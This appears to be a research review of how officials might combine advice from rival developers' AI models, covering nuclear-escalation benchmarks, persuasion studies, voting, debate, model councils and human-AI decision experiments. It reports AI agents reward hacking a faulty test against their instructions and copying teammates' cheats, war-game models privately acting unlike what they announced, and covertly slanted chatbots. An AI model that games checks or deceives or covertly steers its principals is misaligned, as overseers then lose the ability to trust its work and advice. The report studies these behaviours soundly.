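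A later, larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), put 151 nuclear policy scenarios to eight American and Chinese models, varying the countries and wording and asking each question five times. In crises, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and no model recommended nuclear use in 2% or more of its answers. Because the models with the highest and lowest shares were both Chinese, the team did not attribute the difference to the developer's country.

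Here, too, the differences depended on the subject. Of the 28 possible pairs of models, 27 differed significantly on escalation, 10 on arms control and 5 on stopping other countries' nuclear programmes. None differed significantly on whether to build nuclear weapons, because nearly every answer was no. Claude was among the most restrained models in a crisis but declined arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven. A principal therefore can't pick one model for its panel as a hawk and another as a dove and expect them to keep those roles on every subject.

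Individual models also often gave different answers to the same question. The table shows how consistently each model answered the escalation questions when the team asked each question five times with the options in random order.

| Model | All five answers the same | Some answers nuclear, others not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
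| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

If a principal asks DeepSeek and Gemini once each, and DeepSeek recommends a nuclear threat while Gemini recommends restraint, the difference may not come from the developers' slants. DeepSeek might have recommended restraint on the next run. The principal should ask each adviser several times before treating a disagreement as evidence about the advisers. Consistent advice is not necessarily good, though. Gemini was the most consistent model in a crisis, and it also recommended actual nuclear use most often.

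Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The average rate for North Korea was 31%, compared with about 10% for the United States, the lowest rate. This reverses the 2025 pattern, in which the US tended to get more forceful advice, but the earlier test concerned force in general and used older models. Some of these differences may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. The researchers had no expert answers for comparison, so they could not tell which recommendations were biased.

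Offering only two choices also exaggerated the models' opposition to arms control. When the team added "none of the above" to a sample of the arms-control questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and each time they proposed cooperating under certain conditions.

War games let the models respond to each other. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. In games against the other models, Claude won all of those without a deadline but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three-quarters with one. Payne describes a model that seemed passive in open-ended crises but became willing to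 use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat, and the win rates suggest that this was GPT-5.2. Each model played only a dozen games against its rivals, so the exact rates mean little, but the results are a reason not to judge an adviser's temperament from calm conditions.

None of the three models ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, even when it was losing badly. At most, they reduced the level of violence. If advisers behaved the same way in a real crisis, a leader could consult all three companies' models and never hear the case for giving way, unless the leader asked for it explicitly or got it from a person. Instructions can change the advice a model gives. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes two simple interventions that changed how escalatory a model's recommendations were. The paper also notes that escalation is sometimes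 the right choice, so the aim should be to match the advice to the user's needs.

### How far slanted advice moves people

A slant does harm only if it changes what somebody decides. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) divided 3,160 people into three groups, each of which used a chatbot for eight weeks. The first group's chatbot secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

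Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes/no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that although studies show AI is extremely persuasive, there is no sign of persuasion on that scale outside the studies.

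This is reassuring about members of the public who use a chatbot for other things, but less so about officials. The covert chatbot could persuade people only when its subject came up, whereas an official asks the adviser directly about the decision, perhaps many times in a week. In that respect, an official with a covertly slanted adviser is more like someone in the open conversation, but does not know that the adviser is trying to persuade. Knowing this seems to make people harder to persuade. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), researchers showed people a chatbot's persuasive instructions before they talked to it about one of 60 British policy issues. This made the chatbot less persuasive on all 60 issues, by an estimated 2 points or more.

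The experiment also measured opinions, and advice can change a decision without changing anyone's opinion. An official may keep the same view of industrial policy and still approve the wrong factory because the adviser left the best site off the list or underestimated a cost. The chatbot also didn't try to strengthen views that people already held, as a flattering adviser would. And the participants already had a view on the policy, while officials often ask for advice because they don't have one yet. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment on officials, so there is no evidence yet that covert advice would move them by 21 points, or even by 5.

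A rival adviser could point out the missing site, but the principal would then have to choose between two accounts, and the more persuasive one may be less accurate. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models from four developers in experiments with 19,145 people. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok was the least. If the two disagreed on a panel, Claude would have an advantage with a human adjudicator even when Grok was right.

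## Experiments on combining the answers of several models

Choosing a rule for combining the answers before reading them can keep the most persuasive adviser from determining the decision. The rule might be a vote, an average, a debate or a summary written by another model. A fair test compares the combined answer with several answers from one good model, because asking a single model repeatedly tends to give better results than asking it once.

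### Voting

In a vote, the principal gives every adviser the same options and takes the most popular choice. *Debate or Vote* (2025) measured the effect on seven benchmarks, using several answers from the same model as the votes. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, was right 72.0% of the time when it answered once and 76.9% of the time when a majority of five answers decided. A second model's accuracy rose from 62.0% to 72.4%, and neither gain required a second developer.

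A majority vote among different models can be less accurate than the best model alone. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* tested all 455 possible three-model panels from 15 models. On hard exam questions, the majority was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the panel's best member, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. On an easier mix of questions, it was 2 points less accurate. But three answers from different models of similar accuracy beat three answers from the best single model by about 2.7 points, although the advantage on a set of mathematics problems was only 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

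*Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) found a similar pattern when models operated a computer to complete tasks. Each panel made four attempts at a task, and a judging system chose one.

| Models making the four attempts | Chosen attempt succeeded | At least one attempt succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 only | 69.9% | 74.5% |
| Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | 71.6% | 79.1% |
| Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini | 66.0% | 75.6% |
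| Opus 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5 Mini | 68.4% | 80.5% |

Adding a strong model from a second developer improved results slightly, and adding a weak one made them worse. The most varied panel gave the judge the most successes to choose from, but the judge often chose a failed attempt.

A vote also can't produce an answer that no adviser gave. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* tested a large pool of models on 79 science questions in two formats. With multiple choice, every question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without the options, there were 10 questions that no model got right. Some of the multiple-choice successes were probably lucky guesses, which are much less likely when a model has to write its own answer. Most requests for advice are open-ended, so multiple-choice tests probably make panels look safer than they are.

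### Averaging and weighting forecasts

When advisers give probabilities, the principal can take the mean or the median. The median is the middle answer, so one extreme forecast has little effect on it. Researchers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the forecasts, so lower scores are better.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) ran GPT-5.1 with a search tool ten times on each question. Averaging the ten forecasts improved the Brier score by 6.6%, from 0.152 to 0.142. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), the mean and the median of ten forecasts also clearly beat a single forecast. To justify the extra trouble, a panel of models from several developers has to do better than averaging repeated runs of one model.

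Recent panels have shown small gains at best. In *ForecastGym* (2026), where lower scores are better, the mean of four models' final forecasts scored 0.219 and the median 0.215, compared with 0.217 for the best single model. Matching the best model is still useful if nobody knows beforehand which one it will be. But the price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome, scored 0.176, and no blend of models and market beat the market alone. A principal with access to a good outside forecast might therefore gain more from using it than from adding another model.

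In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), averaging seven models' forecasts of 104 football matches improved on the typical model's Brier score by only 0.0047, or less than 1%. The gain was small because the models made similar forecasts, with an average correlation of 0.943 between their probabilities.

The principal can also give more weight to advisers with better records. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested this with 70 forecasters from ForecastBench, a public collection of AI forecasts on real events. They divided the forecasters into 16 overlapping groups and asked whether two weaker models could match the best one in their group. Their most successful rule multiplies each forecast by a weight and adds the results, with a maximum of 100%:

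combined forecast = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂

The team chose the weights that worked best on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the best model. However, the team identified these pairs only after seeing the test results, and a principal has to choose beforehand. With learned weights, 28% of all 1,121 possible pairs matched or beat the best model, compared with 6% with a simple mean. Panels of three to five models added little.

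These results are more encouraging than Kohli's, where clever weighting hardly helped a correlated panel. One difference is that the weights here do not have to add up to 1. If every model overestimates the chance of a yes, as Spiro's three did, weights of 0.4 and 0.4 can correct all of them at once. Peng and colleagues report that correcting each model separately does not generally explain the gains, so combining the models matters too. The method also needs a long record of past questions. Each group had about 500 or more to learn the weights from, but few ministries have 500 comparable decisions with known outcomes.

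### Debate

In a typical debate, each adviser first answers alone. In later rounds, it reads the others' latest answers and can revise its own. A majority vote after the last round decides the final answer.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine studies of systems in which models communicate. Many had compared a team with one answer from one model, which doesn't separate the benefit of discussion from that of extra attempts. In 474 comparisons with repeated sampling or a matched budget, the communicating systems did no better 74% of the time and were 4.2 percentage points less accurate on average. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits of earlier claims, so the collection may be biased against debate. One of the nine was *Debate or Vote*, in which accuracy averaged 74.7% when the advisers voted on their first answers and 71.5% after they debated.

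Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a new experiment in which five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 exam questions for three rounds. They were right 56.7% of the time, compared with 58.1% for voting with the same amount of computing, a difference that could be due to chance. But after debating, all five copies agreed on a wrong answer on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% when they answered separately. Debate had therefore removed much of the disagreement that would have warned a principal.

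A simple model from the same paper shows when debate lowers accuracy. Suppose that in each round a wrong adviser switches to the right answer with probability a, and a right adviser switches to a wrong one with probability b. The advisers' average accuracy then moves towards

a / (a + b)

If a is 20% and b is 10%, this level is 67%. Advisers that start at 50% accuracy improve to 55% after one round, but advisers that start at 80% fall to 76%. The model treats a and b as constant however many of the other advisers are right, but they may vary in real debates. It still explains how the same procedure could help weak advisers and harm strong ones.

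Debate has more to offer when advisers hold different evidence, but they may fail to share it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this by asking five copies of Llama to choose among four candidates. All five saw four facts that favoured a wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six additional facts that favoured the right one. Debate found the right candidate only 18.2% of the time, less than the 25% expected from guessing. When the experimenter replaced the other advisers' messages with text from unrelated questions, the figure was 24.8%. One copy that received all the facts was right 92.5% of the time. All five copies mentioned both of their additional facts in only 6% of cases. With a model like this, a principal should gather the evidence from all the advisers and give it to a fresh one, instead of relying on debate to share it.

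*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about debate. It reports that discussion helped groups of small models with estimation, expert evaluation, forecasting and detecting a stronger model's hidden malicious behaviour. The experiments used cheap models with little time to reason because they were aimed at uses where a strong model is unavailable or too expensive. Such models may gain more from one another than the best models of several developers would.

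### When advisers copy one another

Advisers that see one another's work can pick up bad behavior as well as wrong answers. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one automatic test was faulty and failed correct code. An honest agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

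Among agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7% cheated in this way when working alone. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Rejecting the cheat did not stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheat then cheated too. Agents seem to have taken the accepted mark as permission, while the code showed them how to pass a test that honest work could not.

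One cheating teammate led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning from an honest teammate and 2 after two warnings. But once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning. The choice of model also mattered, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another team had found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a principal can't assume that one developer's models will always resist.

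These were programming tasks, and advisers on policy might behave differently. In a comparable policy case, one adviser would invent a source because the ministry requires one for every figure, and others would do the same after seeing its report approved. Besides collecting the first answers separately, the principal can reduce the risk by starting a new conversation for each question. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% of agents that cheated after starting with an empty record.

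### Model councils

Several products now collect answers from different developers' models and have another model compare them. VentureBeat reports that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published a free program called LLM Council in November 2025. It sends a question to models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Each model ranks the others' answers without seeing which model wrote them, and a "chairman", Google's Gemini 3 by default, writes the final answer from the responses and rankings. When Karpathy used it to discuss a book, the models consistently ranked GPT-5.1's answers highest, but he found them too wordy and preferred Gemini's.

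Commercial versions followed in early 2026. Perplexity, an AI search company, runs a question through three models, then combines the answers and shows where they agree and differ (Castellano, *What is Model Council?*). Microsoft's Council has one OpenAI model and one Anthropic model write separate reports. A judging model then summarizes where the reports agree, where they disagree and which points only one of them raised, and Microsoft keeps both full reports available. vLLM's *Beyond One Model* (2026) describes an open-source design that records which models took part and what happened at each step.

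The published evidence for these products is thin. Design Compass' *Perflexity Model Council, combining answers from multiple AIs* (2026) reports that Perplexity justified its version with internal data showing that models' performance varies by task. That is a reason to try several models, but it doesn't show that the combined answer is better. Microsoft's announcement, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), gives test results only for a different feature, Critique, in which one developer's model drafts a report and a second model revises it. An OpenAI model graded the results on 100 research tasks and scored Critique higher than Microsoft's single-model version, with gains including 2.58 points on factual accuracy and 3.33 on breadth and depth.

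OpenRouter's *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion* comes closer to testing a council. OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models, and its Fusion feature has a judge combine a panel's answers. On the same 100 tasks, a panel of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 scored 69.0%, higher than any individual model. The tasks reward complete reports, so a synthesis can gain points by including material that one of the models missed. That is useful, but the result doesn't show that the judge can identify which model is right when the models contradict each other.

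*Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) independently tested a version of Karpathy's code adapted for eye medicine. It compared 12 individual models with three councils of four and, as its title states, found an improvement. But a council of four makes nine model calls for each question: four answers, four reviews and a synthesis. Some of the benefit could come from the extra computing, the same problem Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found in earlier studies. In the Llama experiment, a similar method, in which a model reads several answers and writes a new one, was 7.2 points less accurate than voting at equal cost.

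### The adjudicator's problem

A council with a single chairman depends on one developer for its final answer. In Karpathy's default setup, a Google model writes the answer that the user reads, and it may favour answers from Google's models. All the questions and answers also pass through OpenRouter, so the four advisers are not under separate control.

An adjudicator may also be unable to tell which adviser to believe. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, GPT-5-mini received a summary of every model's strengths and had to choose the best model for each question, but it chose the same model every time. This was harder than an adjudicator's usual job because GPT-5-mini did not see the models' answers. However, the judge in the computer-use experiment saw the completed attempts and still failed to recognize many of the successful ones.

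A synthesis can also hide a minority that is right. Suppose four advisers approve the design of a dam and a fifth points out that the flood records omit the two worst years. A summary might accurately say that the advisers support the design but have some concerns about the data, yet leave out the fact that should stop the project. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) recommends selecting one of the answers instead of synthesising them. Selection would keep the fifth adviser's argument intact if the adjudicator chose that answer, but would discard it otherwise.

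It is safer to keep the disagreement visible. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) uses one call to Grok 4.6 to compare three anonymous answers, saves the comparison, and then uses a second call to write the final answer. An official can then check whether the final answer dropped an objection that was in the comparison. But the second call receives only the comparison, so the final answer can't recover anything the first call left out. Microsoft's Council keeps the original reports, which avoids this problem if someone reads them. The principal could also have models from two developers write separate summaries, then look for objections that appear in only one.

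### One outlier among three advisers

Suppose a health ministry asks three advisers how likely its only supplier of a vaccine is to fail within a year, and they answer 10%, 15% and 70%. A backup contract costs £2 million and would prevent a loss of £10 million if the supplier failed, so it is worth buying if the probability of failure is above 20%.

The ministry would buy the contract if it used the mean of the estimates, about 32%, but not if it used the median, 15%. Some forecasters instead average the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p, and convert the result back to a probability. That gives 26%, which also favours buying. The decision therefore depends on which rule the ministry uses, and no one has yet asked why the third adviser's estimate is so high.

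An inquiry could lead to several results:

- **The outlier has better evidence.** It found a court filing in which the supplier's bank demands immediate repayment. The ministry checks the filing and gives it to fresh runs of the other two models, which now answer 60% and 65%. The ministry should buy the contract. The mean led to the right decision but understated the danger, and the median led to the wrong decision.
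- **The outlier made a mistake.** It counted late deliveries as failures, and answers 12% once the ministry clarifies the question. The ministry should not buy, and the median was right.
- **All three have the same facts but weigh them differently.** If no adviser has a better record, the mean is reasonable because it takes the 70% seriously without accepting it outright.

If there is no time for an inquiry, the ministry can ask how likely the outlier is to be right. Call this probability q. If the risk is 70% when the outlier is right and 12.5% (the average of the other two answers) when it is wrong, the overall risk is

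12.5% + 57.5% × q

The mean corresponds to a q of one third and the median to a q of about 4%. Buying the contract makes sense if q is above 13%, so the ministry can reject the outlier only if it is fairly sure that the outlier is wrong.

The same figures give the value of an inquiry. If q is one third, buying the contract straight away costs £2 million. If an inquiry could settle who is right, the ministry would buy only when the outlier was right, and the ministry's expected cost would fall to £1.5 million. It should be willing to spend up to £500,000 on such an inquiry.

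The two low answers may also come from models that nearly always make the same mistakes, in which case the ministry has closer to two opinions than three. Averaging the low pair into one opinion of 12.5% raises the mean to 41%, while the median of all three answers stays at 15%.

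## Experiments on people advised by several AI systems

An official at the health ministry who saw the answers 10%, 15% and 70% would probably read all three, compare them with a hunch and decide, rather than apply a formula. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how well 348 Japanese-speaking online workers did this.

Each worker saw short profiles of 50 people. Depending on their group, workers judged whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. They answered alone, read the advice of one, three or five AI advisers, and then gave a final answer.

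The advisers were decision trees rather than chatbots. A decision tree is a simple program that sorts cases by a series of tests. GPT-4o wrote a short explanation of each prediction, based on the three factors that most influenced it. Tsuchiya and Baba chose trees that were each right on 35 of the 50 cases.

Before seeing any advice, the workers were right 64% of the time. On the income task, their final accuracy was 70.6% with one adviser and 73.7% with three. On the dating task, median accuracy was 64% with one adviser and 68% with three. The number of advisers made no significant difference to predictions of reoffending, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. Each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit from having more advisers. The typical worker on the dating task would also have done better by copying a single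 adviser, which was right 70% of the time, than by weighing the advice of three.

### Agreement and dissent

The table shows how often workers with five advisers gave up their own answer when most of the panel contradicted it.

| Split among the advisers | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4–1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3–2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

One dissenter clearly weakened the panel's influence on the reoffending and dating tasks. On the income task, the drop from 88% to 74% could be due to chance.

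Unanimous panels also led people into mistakes. When all three advisers on a smaller panel wrongly contradicted a worker on the income task, the worker kept the right answer only 21% of the time, compared with 60% when one of the three dissented. Tsuchiya and Baba call this over-reliance, but following a unanimous panel usually led to the right answer, because the trees were much more accurate than the workers when the trees all agreed. Nothing in these workers' behaviour suggests they could have recognised a shared error. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) advises doctors not to count repeated agreement among AI agents as a second opinion, and recommends showing doctors unresolved conflicts.

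When the panel split 3–2, reading the advice did not make workers significantly more accurate on any of the three tasks. Their confidence fell on two tasks, and some workers wrote that disagreement among the advisers had confused them. Confusion may not fully explain the lack of improvement, since the advisers probably split on harder cases, where the majority's advice was less useful.

Tsuchiya and Baba also gave some three-adviser panels human faces, names and a conversational tone. These features did not significantly change accuracy or how often workers followed the panel.

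People seem to trust AI advice less when the assessments behind it disagree, even if the advice is no less accurate. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI gave advice by combining two assessments, one based on an image and one on a list of attributes. Some participants saw both assessments as well as the advice, which was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Participants overrode wrong advice in 46.5% of cases when the assessments disagreed and 31.2% when they agreed. But when the assessments disagreed, showing them did not improve decisions, presumably because participants also overrode more of the correct advice.

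*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) found a similar trade-off in three experiments with online workers. The workers judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right on 15 of 20 reviews. When they always saw a second opinion, they followed the AI less often when it was wrong, but also less often when it was right. Accuracy did not improve, and it fell in two of the four versions tested in the second experiment. Telling workers that the second opinion came from another AI rather than a person made little difference. All the second opinions actually came from people, so the experiment shows how workers react to the label, not what a real second model would have added.

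In the third experiment, workers saw a second opinion only if they asked for one. Those who asked at least once followed the AI's mistakes less often without rejecting more of its good advice, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. This suggests that a principal might benefit more from a second adviser by consulting it selectively. The evidence is weaker than that from a fully randomised comparison because the workers chose whether to ask. An official who is confident in a wrong judgement may also never ask for a second opinion.

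### Choosing between advisers that disagree

Online workers have little knowledge of their own to check an AI's answer against. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players in a tournament where each team picked two AI agents as teammates. Entrants in an earlier competition had built the 16 available agents from models such as GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, often combining several in one agent. The players knew the agents only by nicknames.

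In one part of each game, the players agreed on an answer, saw each agent's answer with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer. The players were right 42.8% of the time on their own, and a randomly chosen agent was right 59.4% of the time. The final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with the 77.6% the teams would have scored if they had always known which agent to copy, so the players contributed something that neither agent had.

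When both agents gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time. When the agents disagreed, teams switched only 45% of the time, even if one agent was right. Teams did worst when one agent repeated the team's own mistake, failing to adopt a correct answer 64.5% of the time. A second adviser can give the principal a correct answer the first one missed, but it can also reinforce an error the principal has already made.

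One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted why teams chose the answers they did:

| Main reason for the choice | Share of decisions | Right when used |
|---|---|---|
| The agents agreed | 54.8% | 100% |
| The players' own knowledge | 35.0% | 92.4% |
| An agent's explanation | 4.4% | not given |
| An agent's confidence score | 2.2% | 52.3% |

The perfect record for agreement cannot hold for every question in the tournament, because Gor and colleagues also report that when both agents agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct one more than 10% of the time. The agents' confidence scores were nearly useless for choosing between them because the scores were not on a common scale. A ministry that asks three developers' models how sure they are could have the same problem.

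Explanations helped when they pointed to specific clues in the question, but superficial features such as quotations also swayed players. Players improved with practice. When the agents disagreed, teams' rate of picking the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. But quiz players, unlike most officials, soon find out whether an agent was right.

An official who knows too little to choose between advisers could have them debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological topics, with one defending a true statement and the other a false one. After reading a debate, people chose the true statement 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3% beforehand. When a single copy argued for either the true or the false statement, accuracy went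 from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) made a similar comparison with GPT-4o, except that people could also question the debaters.

In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people who had read a debate between two AI debaters were only slightly more accurate than chance. Their accuracy before the debate was low partly by design, because the researchers had balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. A weighted vote among several readers was 65.3% accurate, but letting readers discuss the debate did not help. Both debaters were the same model, so the benefit came from assigning them opposing sides, not from consulting different developers.

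### Judging separately and combining afterwards

In all of these experiments, a person has to decide how much to trust the advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a procedure that avoids this step. A person and an AI answer the same question separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, decides. This gives the same result as a majority vote among two people and an AI, but the second person is needed only when the first two answers differ.

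Suppose each person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent. The procedure is then right with probability

pa + p(1 − a)p + (1 − p)ap

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the person is right, and where only the AI is right. In the last two, the second person must also be right. Now suppose that one person answers, sees the AI's advice and may change the answer. If that person accepts contradictory advice with probability h when it is right and f when it is wrong, the final answer is right with probability

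pa + p(1 − a)(1 − f) + (1 − p)ah

The formulas differ only in how they handle disagreements. Separate judgment works if people are good at the problem itself, and advice works if they are good at telling right advice from wrong.

Berger and colleagues compared the two approaches on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and rearrest. Separate judgment was more accurate on all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The reason is that people rarely gave way to an AI that contradicted them:

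| When the first person and the AI disagreed | Share of all cases | Advised person ended up right | Second person was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| The AI was wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

In a hundred cases, separate judgment therefore produces nearly eight more right answers than advice when the AI is right and about four fewer when it is wrong. These averages are rounded, so they do not exactly reproduce the overall figure. The advantage depends on the AI usually being right, as it was in 77% of cases. When the AI was wrong, separate judgment was about 12 points less accurate than advice, which is a serious weakness in a safeguard against bad AI answers.

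The comparison also gives separate judgment an advantage, because that procedure uses a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, while the advised person works alone. Berger and colleagues simulated the procedure by pairing answers that people had already given, instead of running it live, and each dataset involved only one AI. The method would also help little where people have no real skill. In a test of spotting fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so a second person's verdict was hardly better than guessing.

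Keeping judgments separate also prevents the person's opinion from influencing the AI's answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a randomised trial with 70 doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. Some doctors consulted the AI from the start. The others diagnosed the case first, then gave the AI their answers along with the case notes. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case before considering the doctor's view, but it did not reliably do so. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen the doctor's answers.

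Both groups of doctors still scored higher than doctors with only ordinary reference sources, averaging 85% when they used AI from the start and 82% when they used it second, compared with 75% without it. But if an official includes a preferred option in a question to four developers' models, all four may favour it for that reason, and the official could mistake this for independent agreement. It is safer for the official to write down a judgment first, leave it out of the question and compare it with the answers afterwards.

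Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined doctors' lists of possible diagnoses with lists from models made by five competing developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. They used 2,133 written medical cases and more than 40,000 diagnoses that doctors had already given. Their formula gave more weight to higher-ranked diagnoses and to more accurate sources.

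The mixed groups did better than individual doctors, individual models, groups of doctors or groups of models. Adding one doctor generally helped even though most of the models were more accurate than the average doctor. When a given model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual doctor included it 30% to 38% of the time. Two models were also more likely than a doctor and a model to give the same wrong first choice. The most useful addition to a panel of several models may therefore be a person who answers before seeing the models' answers.

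The doctors in this study never saw the models' answers, so the study shows what a formula can do with their judgments, not how a doctor would respond to five AI opinions. The models dated from 2024 or earlier. The cases came from an educational platform whose editors may have left out very easy and very difficult ones. Zöller and colleagues expect smaller gains in ordinary practice.

### The missing experiment with senior decision-makers

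No published experiment appears to have given ministers, military commanders or chief executives answers from competing developers' models and measured what they decided. Zöller and colleagues used rival models, but nobody read the models' answers. The quiz players read answers from agents built on rival models, but their questions had short, known answers and little was at stake. A senior official may have weeks to decide, staff who summarise the advice, and a political reason to prefer one answer. Staff could catch mistakes that an online worker would miss, or they could remove dissenting answers before the official sees them.

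None of these experiments included an adviser whose developer stood to gain from the decision, either. People follow advisers who agree with each other and distrust confident outliers, which makes sense when advisers are honest but could lead people to reject the only adviser without a conflict of interest.

A useful trial would give officials the files on past decisions whose outcomes are known but not famous. One group would see one answer from each of three developers' models, and a comparison group would see three answers from a single model. Half of each group would record a judgment before reading the models' answers. In some panels, the researchers could secretly instruct one adviser to favour a supplier, then check whether officials noticed and whether their decisions changed.

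## How governments and firms use several AI vendors today

At least one head of government has consulted rival developers' models. In August 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the business newspaper Dagens industri that he often used ChatGPT and Le Chat, a chatbot from the French developer Mistral, for a second opinion. He asked them what others had done and whether he should think the complete opposite. Critics objected that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT, and his spokesman replied that no security-sensitive information went into the chatbots.

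Kristersson apparently used the chatbots for a second opinion on his own view or his staff's. He did not describe putting the same question to both chatbots and comparing the replies. Many larger institutions now have contracts with several AI vendors, but there is little sign that they ask rival models the same question.

### The US military

In July 2025, the Pentagon chose Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to help it use advanced AI, with a contract worth up to $200 million for each (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025). But of the four, only Anthropic had models in classified workflows, through a partnership with the software company Palantir, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). Officers therefore could not consult a second developer from this group on classified questions.

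The unclassified side also began with a single developer. GenAI.mil, a portal for more than 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow.

Anthropic, which develops Claude, wanted contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on using the models for "all lawful purposes". Talks failed, and by March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, a label the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries.

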